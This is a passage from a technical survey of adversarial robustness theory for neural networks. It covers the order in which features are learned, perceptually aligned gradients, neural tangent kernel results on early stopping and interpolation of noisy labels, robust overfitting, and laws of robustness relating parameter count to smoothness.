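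Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks used the same information. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing them on artificial ones during training. In one test, they altered pictures of one class just enough for their mean and covariance to match those of another class. If a network relies on these statistics, it should assign the altered pictures to the new class. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, a modern convolutional network did so more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Later in training, this rate fell, often below 10%.

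Belrose and colleagues also generated pictures that match a class's mean and covariance but are otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these pictures well early in training and worse later. The fake MNIST digits are easy to read, but the fake CIFAR-10 pictures "look nothing like their respective classes". Whether early features seem meaningful therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and someone who studied only MNIST could reasonably conclude that networks first learn what people see.

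*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) found the same order on artificial data, where two-layer networks learned the mean, then the covariance and then the higher-order statistics, with long plateaus in between. The last stage may be especially hard for a kernel that never changes. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) reports that, on its artificial data, ordinary networks need far fewer examples to learn from higher-order statistics than random-feature models, which train only the output weights on a fixed random layer. A constant NTK also has fixed features, though different ones, so it may be poorly suited to learning object parts.

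### Early, robust, useful and interpretable

Tsilivis and Kempe found that the leading features were learned early, tended to be robust and looked meaningful. Many of the features are also useful. These properties are distinct, and for any two of them, a feature can have one without the other. "Early" describes when the network fits a feature, "useful" describes how well the feature predicts the label on clean images, "robust" describes how well it does so on attacked images, and "interpretable" means a person can recognise what it represents.

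| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Robust | In a simplified dataset of Shah and colleagues, a network relies first on the simplest coordinate, even when the gap between the classes is much smaller along it. |
| Early | Useful | Brightness varies greatly between pictures but has the same distribution in both classes. |
| Early | Interpretable | Networks classify the fake CIFAR-10 pictures of Belrose and colleagues early in training, although people can't recognise them. |
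| Robust | Useful | A feature has nearly the same value on every picture. No small change flips its sign, but it can't separate two equally common classes. |
| Robust | Interpretable | A classifier built on the kernel of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 is partly robust, but Loo and colleagues found the kernel's top eigenvectors largely uninterpretable. |
| Useful | Interpretable | Some late features in Tsilivis and Kempe's kernels predict the label but look random. |

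Some of the examples are less direct than others. Those from Belrose and Loo concern whole networks or kernels, and the brightness example is hypothetical. The row on robustness without usefulness depends on how robustness is defined. A constant feature keeps an accuracy of 50% on two balanced classes, so it is robust under Tsilivis and Kempe's definition but not under that of Ilyas and colleagues.

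### Are robust networks more like people?

Adversarial training made the eigenvectors in Loo and colleagues' pictures recognisable, which fits earlier findings about input gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for a robust one it often shows the outline of the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with first observing this. Santurkar and colleagues then used such gradients to generate simple images by repeatedly changing a picture in the direction that raises one class's score. Ganz and colleagues found that, conversely, training a network to have more recognisable gradients can make it more robust.

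Loo and colleagues asked whether the recognisable patterns come from the kernel or from how the network combines the kernel's features into class scores. Their images depend on single eigenvectors, without that combination, so the result suggests that the patterns are already in the kernel. Unlike the initial kernel, the trained kernel depends on the labels, because they influenced the parameters during training.

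Two 2026 papers describe similar evidence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* compared face-recognition networks and found that the more robust ones generally had more recognisable gradients. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks showed the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites earlier work in which adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to high-frequency patterns that people don't notice.

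Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They assume that natural pictures lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. The gradient at any picture has one part along this surface and one part perpendicular to it. If these parts have lengths 3 and 1, the perpendicular part accounts for 1/(9 + 1) = 10% of the squared length. Very small random noise changes the output in proportion to the gradient, so noise perpendicular to the surface also causes 10% of the average squared change in output. A network that is relatively insensitive to changes off the surface must therefore have gradients that lie mostly along it, where they resemble differences between natural pictures.

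Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about its label from those that don't. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier involve only the informative parts, and they hypothesise that this makes gradients recognisable. But the informative parts need not be the object, since a blue background is informative if it predicts "ship". They acknowledge that in tasks with many varied classes, the background may correlate with the class, so an image may have no uninformative parts.

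The evidence that robust gradients match human perception has mostly been visual. Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers used one name for several effects and described them only qualitatively. They also warn that some explanation methods produce striking pictures unrelated to how the model behaves. Their measure compares a network's gradients with a generative model's, so it is quantitative but still doesn't involve human judgements.

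*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) comes closer to comparing models with human perception. It tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the BAPPS dataset, which records which of two altered images people consider more similar to an original. One version of CLIP scored 69.1 on average, and its adversarially trained counterparts scored 74.1. However, adversarial training didn't improve that version's score on one of the dataset's six parts. The test also measures judgements of similarity, so it can't show whether people would recognise the features the model uses.

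Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that even the most robust networks are still very unlike people. For each class, they consider all the images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

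(Σ_j s_j)² / Σ_j s_j²

where s_j is the variance along direction j. If three directions vary equally and the rest don't vary at all, the ratio is 3. For real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, it is about 10. For an ordinary network, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network confidently accepts a vast range of images that people would call noise.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, but even the most robust had values far above those for natural pictures. Samples resembled what people see only for the few classes with the lowest values. This is consistent with the results on gradients, which describe how a network responds to small changes to a real photograph. A network can have recognisable gradients at real photographs and still classify images far from any photograph with high confidence.

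## Does training a wide network for longer make it easier to fool?

Training a wide network for longer can make it easier to fool, especially when the labels are noisy. Hou, Peng and Yang prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) that stopping training at the right time makes a wide ReLU network as robust as any method can be, up to a constant factor. They also prove that if training continues until the network fits every noisy label, its error under attack can grow without limit. Both results apply to fully connected networks in the kernel regime, trained normally on clean inputs.

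The task is regression, so the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each label is y = f\*(x) + ξ, where f\* is the true function and ξ is random noise. An input x has d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the training inputs cover this whole cube fairly evenly. The attacker can move a test input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, which plays the role of the budget ε. The adversarial risk of a predictor f̂ is

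the average over training sets and test inputs x of max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f\*(x))²

With r = 0, this is the ordinary squared error. The attacked prediction is compared with the true value at the original input, so even a perfect copy of f\* has a positive risk if f\* changes between x and x′.

### The kernel's function space

How well a network can do depends on how smooth f\* is. A Sobolev space of smoothness s contains the functions whose high-frequency parts are small enough that the sum, over all frequencies k, of k^(2s) times the squared size of the part at k is finite. When s is a whole number, this means roughly that the function has s derivatives whose squares have a finite average.

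Hou and colleagues show that, for d inputs, the functions with a finite norm under the ReLU NTK are exactly those in the Sobolev space of smoothness (d+1)/2. The eigenvalues found by Bietti and Mairal suggest why. The network's bias terms act like an extra input fixed at 1, so the kernel depends mainly on angles between vectors in d+1 dimensions. On the sphere in that space, the eigenvalue at frequency k shrinks like k^(−(d+1)). The kernel's squared norm divides each squared component by its eigenvalue, so it weights frequency k by about k^(d+1). A Sobolev norm of smoothness s uses the weight k^(2s), and the two match when s = (d+1)/2. A function of one input therefore needs one derivative to belong to the space, and a function of nine inputs needs five.

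### The best achievable rate

If f\* has smoothness s, the lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The second term is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples. It shrinks as n grows, but more slowly in higher dimensions unless f\* is also smoother. The first term is the error caused by the attack, and no amount of data removes it. If f\* has a slope of about 1, moving the input by r changes the true value by about r, so the squared error is about r². Functions with s below 1 can change more abruptly, so the exponent is smaller for them.

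With one input, s = 1 and 1,000 examples, the second term is 1,000^(−2/3) = 0.01. If we ignore constants, the attack therefore adds little until r reaches about 0.1.

A network trained by gradient descent in very small steps reaches this rate if it stops at time

t\* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d))

This requires a network wide enough to stay close to its kernel prediction, and s > d/2, which ensures that f\* is bounded. The stopping time can be set without knowing the attack size r, but it depends on s, which is usually unknown. Hou and colleagues also give a method that sets the level of smoothing automatically and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate, but it uses penalised kernel regression, not a neural network.

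### Early stopping as a filter

Early stopping works because noise and signal lie along different eigenvectors. The training loss here is an average over the n examples, so a network stopped at time t has largely learned the patterns whose λ_i/n is well above 1/t and learned little of those whose λ_i/n is well below it.

A rough calculation shows why t\* is a good place to stop. In the example with one input and 1,000 training points, the formula gives t\* = 1,000^(2/3) = 100. The values λ_i/n shrink like 1/k², so by that time the network has learned the waves up to a frequency of about 10.

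| | Stop at t = 100 | Stop at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest frequency learned | 10 | 100 |
| Part of f\* still missing (squared error) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Fitted noise (squared error) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Squared slope of the fitted noise | 0.3 | 300 |

The numbers leave out constants. Noise of variance 1 contributes about 1/n to each learned wave, so fitting ten times as many waves fits ten times as much noise. The added waves are steeper, and the squared slope of the fitted noise therefore grows about a thousandfold. At t\*, the missing signal and the fitted noise are equally large and the slope is still moderate. The proof likewise relies on the function's norm staying bounded up to t\*, which limits how far an attacker can move the output.

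### Fitting every label

As training time t goes to infinity, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits every training label exactly, including its noise. An attacker then no longer needs to know anything about the kernel. The ball of radius r around a test input contains on the order of n·r^d training inputs, and the prediction at each of them equals f\* plus that example's noise. The attacker moves the test input to the one with the most extreme noise.

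With normally distributed noise, the largest of 10 values is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. The squared maximum of N values grows like log N. Hou and colleagues accordingly prove that the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

log(n·r^d)

once n is large enough. The conditions are that the noise is Gaussian, f\* is bounded and n·r^d goes to infinity, so that more and more training inputs fall within the attacker's reach. The risk then has no upper limit. A predictor that always outputs zero would eventually be safer, because its risk stays bounded.

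The bound also applies to a network that hasn't quite converged, as long as it has trained for longer than n^(6/d + 1). To show this, Hou and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. A network takes very long to fit different labels on two nearly identical inputs, and the threshold is set late enough for it to have done so. With one-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, the threshold is 1,000⁷ = 10²¹, compared with t\* = 100. The theorems don't cover training times between these two values or show when the risk starts to rise.

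Their experiments address this gap by computing the exact kernel predictions over time for a noisy sine wave with one input, a similar function with five inputs, and a medical dataset with ten measurements for predicting the progression of diabetes. They report that the risk fell to a minimum and then rose in all three cases, at r = 0, 0.02 and 0.05. It rose drastically for the single input but levelled off at a high value in the other two cases. The risk at r = 0 is ordinary error, so some of the late increase is probably ordinary overfitting.

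They also trained a real network with 100,000 hidden units on ten points, and its risk again followed a U-shaped curve over training time. At the best stopping time the network's function was smooth, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points. Averaging predictions over random changes to the input, after discarding extreme values, kept the risk stable for the one-input sine wave but performed poorly on the other two datasets.

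### When ordinary test error hides the damage

A predictor can fit all the noise and still have an ordinary error that goes to zero. Moritz Haas and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding a very narrow, spiky kernel to the NTK. Hou and colleagues use the version

k_n(x, x′) = Θ(x, x′) + n^(−1/5) · exp(−‖x − x′‖ / n^(−3/d))

The smooth part of the kernel fits f\*, and the spikes fit the noise. With a one-dimensional input and 1,000 training examples, neighbouring training points are about 0.001 apart and each spike is about 10⁻⁹ wide. Together the spikes cover about a millionth of the interval, so a random test input almost never lands on one, but an attacker who can move the input by a few thousandths can always reach one. The adversarial risk therefore grows at least as fast as log(n·r^d), as it does for the plain NTK.

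The problem isn't specific to kernels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that every method that fits noisy labels exactly pays for it under attack, in the worst case over smooth functions f\*. The result covers neural networks of any architecture, and attacks measured by the largest change to one coordinate as well as by Euclidean distance. If a method fits each label only to within δ, the extra risk is the average of

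max over the training inputs within reach of (|ξ_i| − δ)², counting only those with |ξ_i| > δ

The extra term becomes negligible when δ is larger than a constant times √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise value in the training set. If δ is only about as large as typical noise, the adversarial risk stops shrinking with n as soon as the attacker can reach one training input on average.

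Peng and Yang compared several methods on 80 noisy samples of the function x³ − x between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error with and without an attack.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression, which doesn't interpolate | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial regression with a singular kernel, which does | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network, which does | 0.823 | 2.639 |

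Without an attack, the first two methods are almost equally good. Under attack, the interpolating method's error is five times the other's. More data widened the gap on another function with r = 0.1, where going from 80 to 300 samples reduced the non-interpolating method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel method's from 1.233 to 2.246. An interpolating method gains a spike with every new noisy example.

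They found a similar pattern in an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers, trained to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack with r = 0.1, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The median error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary test error at epoch 30, so someone who used ordinary test error to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. The late rise was smaller when the network used all seven predictors.

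That last result fits the theory, because n·r^d shrinks quickly as d grows. Suppose 60,000 pictures the size of MNIST digits were spread evenly over the cube of all possible pictures. An attacker would need to be able to change every pixel by about 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, to have an average of one training picture within reach. Real digits are more clustered, but an imperceptible change to a photograph is still unlikely to turn it into a different training photograph. The logarithmic bound therefore explains little about standard attacks on images. Both papers also keep d fixed while n grows, and Hou and colleagues leave open the case where d grows too.

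### Damage without label noise

Longer training can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear regression with more input coordinates than examples. Each label is exactly θ\*·x, where θ\* has length 1, and the coordinates of x are independent with equal variance. The attacker can move x only perpendicular to θ\*, so the correct label never changes.

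With too few examples to determine θ\*, the minimum-norm interpolant recovers only the part of θ\* that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs. Its weight vector should have a component of 1 along θ\* and none perpendicular to it. With twice as many input dimensions as examples, both components are about 0.5, and the attacker exploits the perpendicular one.

Shrinking all the weights by 20% is a crude approximation of stopping early. It raises the ordinary error from 0.50 to 0.52, because the weights' component along θ\* moves further from 1. But under an attack of size 0.4, the error falls from 0.77 to 0.73, according to the formula of Donhauser and colleagues. Their theorem covers ridge regression, which penalises large weights and behaves much like early stopping. They also trained shallow networks to separate the digits 1 and 3 after removing doubtful examples from MNIST, and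 those stopped early were more robust than those trained to convergence.

The perpendicular weights in this model are errors caused by a lack of data and, unlike useful non-robust features, they don't help to predict the label. A network would learn a useful non-robust feature even from unlimited, perfectly labelled data. Tsilivis and Kempe studied this second kind of late learning and found that many late NTK features are accurate but fragile.

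The earlier linear example with x₁ and x₂ shows that longer training can still make a model easier to fool under the theorems above. The true function there is 0.8·x₁ + 8·x₂, and x₂ barely varies. A model that has learned this function perfectly has no ordinary error, but an attack with r = 0.1 gives it an adversarial risk of 0.65. A model that stopped training before it learned x₂ has an ordinary error of 0.16, but its adversarial risk under the same attack is only about 0.22.

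This is consistent with early stopping being optimal, because the best achievable rate ignores constant factors, and here the constant in front of r² is about 65. In the analysis by Hou and colleagues, the steepness of x₂ is part of f\*, so learning it counts as success, and the error it causes under attack is part of the unavoidable first term. Their stopping time also grows with n, so a network with more data should train for longer and will learn more of such features. Stopping at t\* prevents the network from fitting most of the label noise, but avoiding fragile features as well may require stopping sooner, which increases the ordinary error.

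### Adversarial training with a fixed kernel

Adversarial training aims at robustness directly, and early work on the kernel regime studied whether it converges. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that, given suitable training time, it can match the best robust parameters within a small neighbourhood of the initial ones. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as a first attempt at a convergence theory and extends the analysis to ReLU networks without extra projection steps. This convergence concerns the loss on attacked training inputs, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs.

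Robust accuracy on test data often peaks and then declines as adversarial training continues. Rice and colleagues described this pattern, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Fu and Wang explain it with the NTK in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023; journal version 2025).

They replace the attacker's fixed budget with a search that follows the gradient for a set time S at an adjustable speed η_i. With squared loss, the search increases the error on training picture i. If the output's gradient with respect to the pixels stays constant, with squared length G_i, the error grows by a factor of exp(η_i·S·G_i). The next training step is proportional to this larger error, so the network learns from picture i faster by the same factor. The average prediction of an infinitely wide network becomes

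f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t))) Y

This is the formula for ordinary training with the training time t replaced by a diagonal matrix Ξ(t), whose entries give each training picture its own training time. If an attack makes the error on one picture 2.7 times as large and leaves another unchanged, the first picture's training time advances 2.7 times as fast. Partway through training, the network has therefore fitted the labels in different proportions than it would have under ordinary training.

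In this model, if adversarial training runs long enough, the exponential term vanishes and the network converges to the same minimum-norm interpolant that ordinary training reaches. Adversarial training changes only the path to that solution, so any robustness gained along the way disappears.

The explanation depends on strong simplifications. Fu and Wang assume small perturbations for this last step and keep the pixel gradients of the linearised network at their initial values, although the gradient an attacker uses normally changes as the network learns. Their proof that real networks follow the linearised one lets the number of inputs go to infinity along with the widths. The model also leaves little room for adversarial training to differ from ordinary training. If the attack increased the error by the same factor on every picture, adversarial training would only speed up ordinary training.

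Fu and Wang use the formula to train an infinitely wide network for robustness, a method they call Adv-NTK. It tunes the clock times to reduce the loss on attacked validation pictures. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to build the kernel predictor and 2,000 for validation. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarially trained | Kernel, fully trained | Adv-NTK |
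|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, depth 3 | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Fully connected, depth 5 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| Fully connected, depth 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Convolutional, depth 3 | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| Convolutional, depth 10 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 13.1% |

For every architecture in the table, the kernel with tuned clocks is more robust than the fully trained one, which suggests that training to the end is a poor way to get robustness. The deep finite networks scored exactly 10%, the accuracy of guessing, which suggests that their training failed and makes the kernel's advantage over them less impressive. Because the kernel baseline is fully trained, the table can't separate the benefit of individual clocks from the benefit of stopping early with a single clock.

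Robust overfitting can also occur when the effect of adversarial training doesn't fade. Donhauser and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained adversarially with logistic loss on noiseless data. If such a classifier can fit all the perturbed training examples, training converges to the boundary with the largest margin around them, which generally differs from the boundary that ordinary training reaches. With eight times as many input dimensions as training examples, stopping early still gave lower error on new data than training to convergence, both with and without an attack.

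## Is vulnerability inevitable when the kernel stays fixed?

Hou and colleagues proved that a wide network in the kernel regime can be as robust as any method, up to a constant factor, if it stops training at the right time. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved that a single gradient step fools every two-layer ReLU network whose weights have stayed close enough to their random starting values. These results seem to conflict, but they can both hold because the weakness that Wang and colleagues found comes mostly from the random function a network computes before training, which Hou and colleagues cancel.

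### Untrained networks are nearly linear

The argument begins with a linear function w·x, where w is a random vector of length 1. Suppose the input x has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is √d. Because w is random, the output is usually about 1. The gradient is w itself, so moving x a distance of about 1 against it is enough to reverse the output's sign. That distance is 1/√d of the input's length, or 1/28 for an MNIST digit and about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A step of the same length in a random direction would change the output by only about 1/√d.

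Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that random two-layer networks behave the same way. They scale the weights so that, at an input of length √d,

- the output is about 1
- the gradient has length about 1
- the second derivative in any direction is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

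Because the second derivative is so small, the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance of about √d. The attacker needs to move it only about 1, and the network is practically linear over that distance. This version of the argument requires a smooth activation function. For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly, and they show that the attacker can also use the same direction for every input. They think the theorem confirms Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that adversarial examples come from near-linearity.

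Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The constants grow exponentially with depth, and the result fails for very deep random networks, which compute an almost constant function. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves for a broader class of two-layer networks that one step reverses the output's sign, while the step's length relative to the input's shrinks to zero.

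An untrained network doesn't classify anything, so reversing the sign of its output isn't yet a mistake. The theorems of Bubeck and colleagues also require the width to stay below an exponential function of d or of a power of d, so they don't cover the infinite-width limit in which the NTK is exactly constant.

### Training that barely moves the weights

Wang and colleagues extended the argument to trained networks. They use inputs of length 1 and larger initial weights, so the random network's output is still about 1 but its gradient has length about √d. They call training lazy if the weight vector of each of the m hidden units ends within C₀/√m of its initial value, for some constant C₀.

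Such small movements change each unit's contribution by at most C₀/m, so all m units together change the output by at most C₀. The gradient's norm also stays at least √d/4, because only about √m of the units can switch on or off as their weights move. Since the output is bounded and the gradient is of order √d, a step of order 1/√d is enough to change the output's sign.

The theorem covers all the networks in this region at once, so it holds however they were trained. For any data on the unit sphere, attacks of about this size cause an error rate of at least 90%. Adversarial training therefore can't help unless it moves the weights outside the region. This casts doubt on the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that a robust network exists near the starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be false, although the two papers' settings differ in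 some technical respects.

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a multiple of exp(d^0.24). If we ignore the constant in the upper limit, no width qualifies until d reaches about 3 million. For MNIST, where d = 784, the lower limit is about 9 million and the upper limit is about 140. Still, the pattern seems to hold more widely, since in tests on the digits 0 and 1, the step needed to fool networks of ordinary width shrank roughly like 1/√d. The constant multiplying 1/√d can be sizeable, however. For adversarially trained networks kept near their starting point, the critical step was about 5/√d, which is 18% of the length of a full-size digit.

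The proof also shows that nearly all of the steepness the attacker exploits is there before training. The initial gradient has length √d. Up to constants, training changes it by at most C₀ + √d/m^(1/4), which stays bounded at the widths the theorem requires.

Hou and colleagues remove this initial function by training the difference between two copies of a network that start with identical weights, so the output and its gradient start at zero for every input. The weights are still random, but they come in matched pairs, so Wang's theorem, which requires independent weights, does not apply.

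### What remains without the initial function

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, study the learned part of the function separately. Their target is a quadratic function, xᵀBx plus a constant, and the network learns from infinitely many noiseless examples. They measure non-robustness by the average squared length of the network's gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target.

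Suppose B is a multiple of the identity matrix and the model is a linearised network without its initial function. If the network's width m is half of d, its squared error is half that of always predicting zero, and its squared gradient is half the target's. Once m reaches d, the error is zero and the gradient matches the target's. In this setting, the fixed-kernel model is no steeper than its target.

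Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it follows from their choice of target. For quadratic functions centred on zero, the average squared value and the average squared slope are both proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the function's matrix. The best approximation splits the target's matrix B into a learned part and a perpendicular missing part, whose squared sizes add up to that of B. A model that has learned less of the target is therefore flatter.

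They also report that keeping the initial function leaves the test error unchanged but makes the model less robust. These claims can't both be true when m is at least d. The test error is then zero, so the model and the target are the same quadratic function and have the same slope. With unlimited data and enough units, training can remove the initial function completely. It does harm when the weights move too little to cancel it, as in Wang's theorem, or when the data are finite and part of it remains between the training inputs.

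Greater width might also make networks more vulnerable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, bound the gradient of the loss for networks near their starting point by a multiple of √(mH), where m is the width and H is the number of layers. They conclude that wider networks are less stable, but an upper bound can grow while the gradient does not. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, for example, the gradient has length about 1 at every width their theorem covers.

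Wu and colleagues also found that widening an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tenfold lowered the share of pictures that kept their predicted class under attack from 69.3% to 67.3%. Robust accuracy still rose from 47.8% to 54.2%, because the wider network classified more pictures correctly before the attack.

### Fitting noise smoothly takes many parameters

There is also a reason to think that large networks are necessary for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered any model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs have length about 1, the model's steepest slope L must be at least about

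(e/σ) · √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and e is how far the average squared training error falls below σ². Merely fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded slope takes about nd. For MNIST, those numbers are 60,000 and 47 million.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are random choices of +1 and −1.

1. On high-dimensional data, a function with a small slope is nearly constant over most inputs. It therefore can't output both labels often, and one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
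2. The chance that one such function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so it is likely to contain one that fits only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

The first step relies on an assumption about the data called isoperimetry, which holds for normally distributed inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard concentration bound only for functions whose slope is below about √d. The law also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) had conjectured the law for two-layer networks without that restriction. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies this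 case.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the robust MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison "highly speculative". Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced d, the number of pixels, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. The networks' robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at three million.

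The law doesn't make vulnerability inevitable in the kernel regime. Very wide networks have far more than nd parameters, so the bound places almost no restriction on them. It also applies only to models that fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid this. But having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit and doesn't guarantee one, so a very wide network could still be steep.

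### When enough parameters are enough

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked which models are robust once they satisfy the law. They define the sensitivity at a new input z as

‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

If this quantity stays bounded as d grows, an attacker has to change the input by a fixed share of its length to have a given effect, but if the quantity grows with d, a smaller and smaller share is enough.

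The first model uses random features, so only the output weights are trained. When it fits n noisy labels exactly, its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however wide it is. The proof requires n to be well below d^1.5. The second model is a linearised two-layer network that starts with zero output and has an even activation function (one that gives the same value for u and −u, such as u²). Its sensitivity is at most of order log(m) · √(nd/p), which matches the law apart from the logarithm, so the model is robust once p is somewhat larger than nd.

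Robustness seems to depend more on the activation function than on whether the model uses the NTK or random features. In experiments by Bombari and colleagues, the sensitivity of random features with u² kept falling as the model grew. The sensitivity of the NTK model with tanh, which isn't an even function, levelled off at about ten times the value for u². The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

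Comparing two kernels shows why. For inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the kernel that Tsilivis and Kempe used for ReLU networks is (½ − θ/2π) · x·x′, while the activation u² gives a multiple of (x·x′)². In high dimensions, a new input is nearly perpendicular to most training inputs. At a right angle, the ReLU kernel has a slope of ¼, so moving x slightly towards x′ raises their similarity by about a quarter of the distance moved. The squared kernel has a slope of zero there, because moving x towards x′ or away from it changes their similarity by the same amount.

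If the labels contain noise, the model fits it by adding a small multiple of the kernel around each training input, positive or negative depending on that example's noise. With the ReLU kernel, an attacker can move towards all the inputs with positive noise and away from those with negative noise in a single step. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions and they are nearly perpendicular, the combined slope is about √n times that from one example, or 30 times for 900 examples. Widening the network doesn't help, because the infinite-width kernel itself produces this slope. With the squared kernel, the examples' contributions to the slope nearly vanish.

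Bombari and colleagues express the same effect through an "interaction matrix", which measures how the gradient of the features at z aligns with the features of the training inputs. For random features, the matrix's leading term is proportional to the square of the activation function's average slope. That slope is zero for an even function, so the term vanishes.

Their robustness theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than input coordinates, because it assumes that the width grows no faster than d, while bounded sensitivity requires the width to exceed n. For CIFAR-10, that means fewer than 3,072 of the 50,000 training pictures. An even network without bias terms also gives x and −x the same output, so it can't learn a simple linear function. The theorem guarantees that the model fits its training labels without being steep at typical new inputs. It doesn't guarantee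 that the model predicts well, or limit its steepest slope across all inputs, which is the quantity in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

### How optimality and vulnerability fit together

The theorems differ in what they hold fixed, as the table shows. Here n is the number of training examples and r is the attack's Euclidean size.

| Result | Model | Data | Input dimension | Attack size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
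| Bubeck and colleagues | Untrained two-layer network | Any one input | Grows | About 1/√d of the input's length | One step reverses the sign |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network near its random start | Any data on a sphere | Grows | About 1/√d of the input's length | At least 90% error |
| Bombari and colleagues | Random features, all labels fitted | Noisy labels, n well below d^1.5 | Grows | A shrinking share of the input's length | Not robust at any width |
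| Bombari and colleagues | NTK with even activation, all labels fitted | n below d | Grows | A fixed share of the input's length | Robust with somewhat more than nd parameters |
| Hou and colleagues | ReLU NTK, stopped early | Noisy labels, smooth target | Fixed | Any r up to 1 | Best possible rate |
| Hou and colleagues | ReLU NTK, all labels fitted | Noisy labels | Fixed | n·r^d must grow | Error under attack grows without limit |

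Even without the difference in starting functions, the optimality result wouldn't rule out the kind of small but damaging attack that Wang and colleagues describe. The result treats the dimension d as fixed, so the attack term in the best rate, r², leaves out a constant factor that can depend on d. If a function has a slope of √d, an attack of size r changes its output by about √d·r, and the square of that change is d·r². With d fixed at 784, this is 784·r², which still counts as order r². Yet an attack of size 1/√d changes the output by about 1, enough to reverse a typical answer.

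Hou and colleagues also require the target function to have smoothness above d/2. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, that means roughly 392 derivatives or more, so the guarantee covers only extremely smooth functions.

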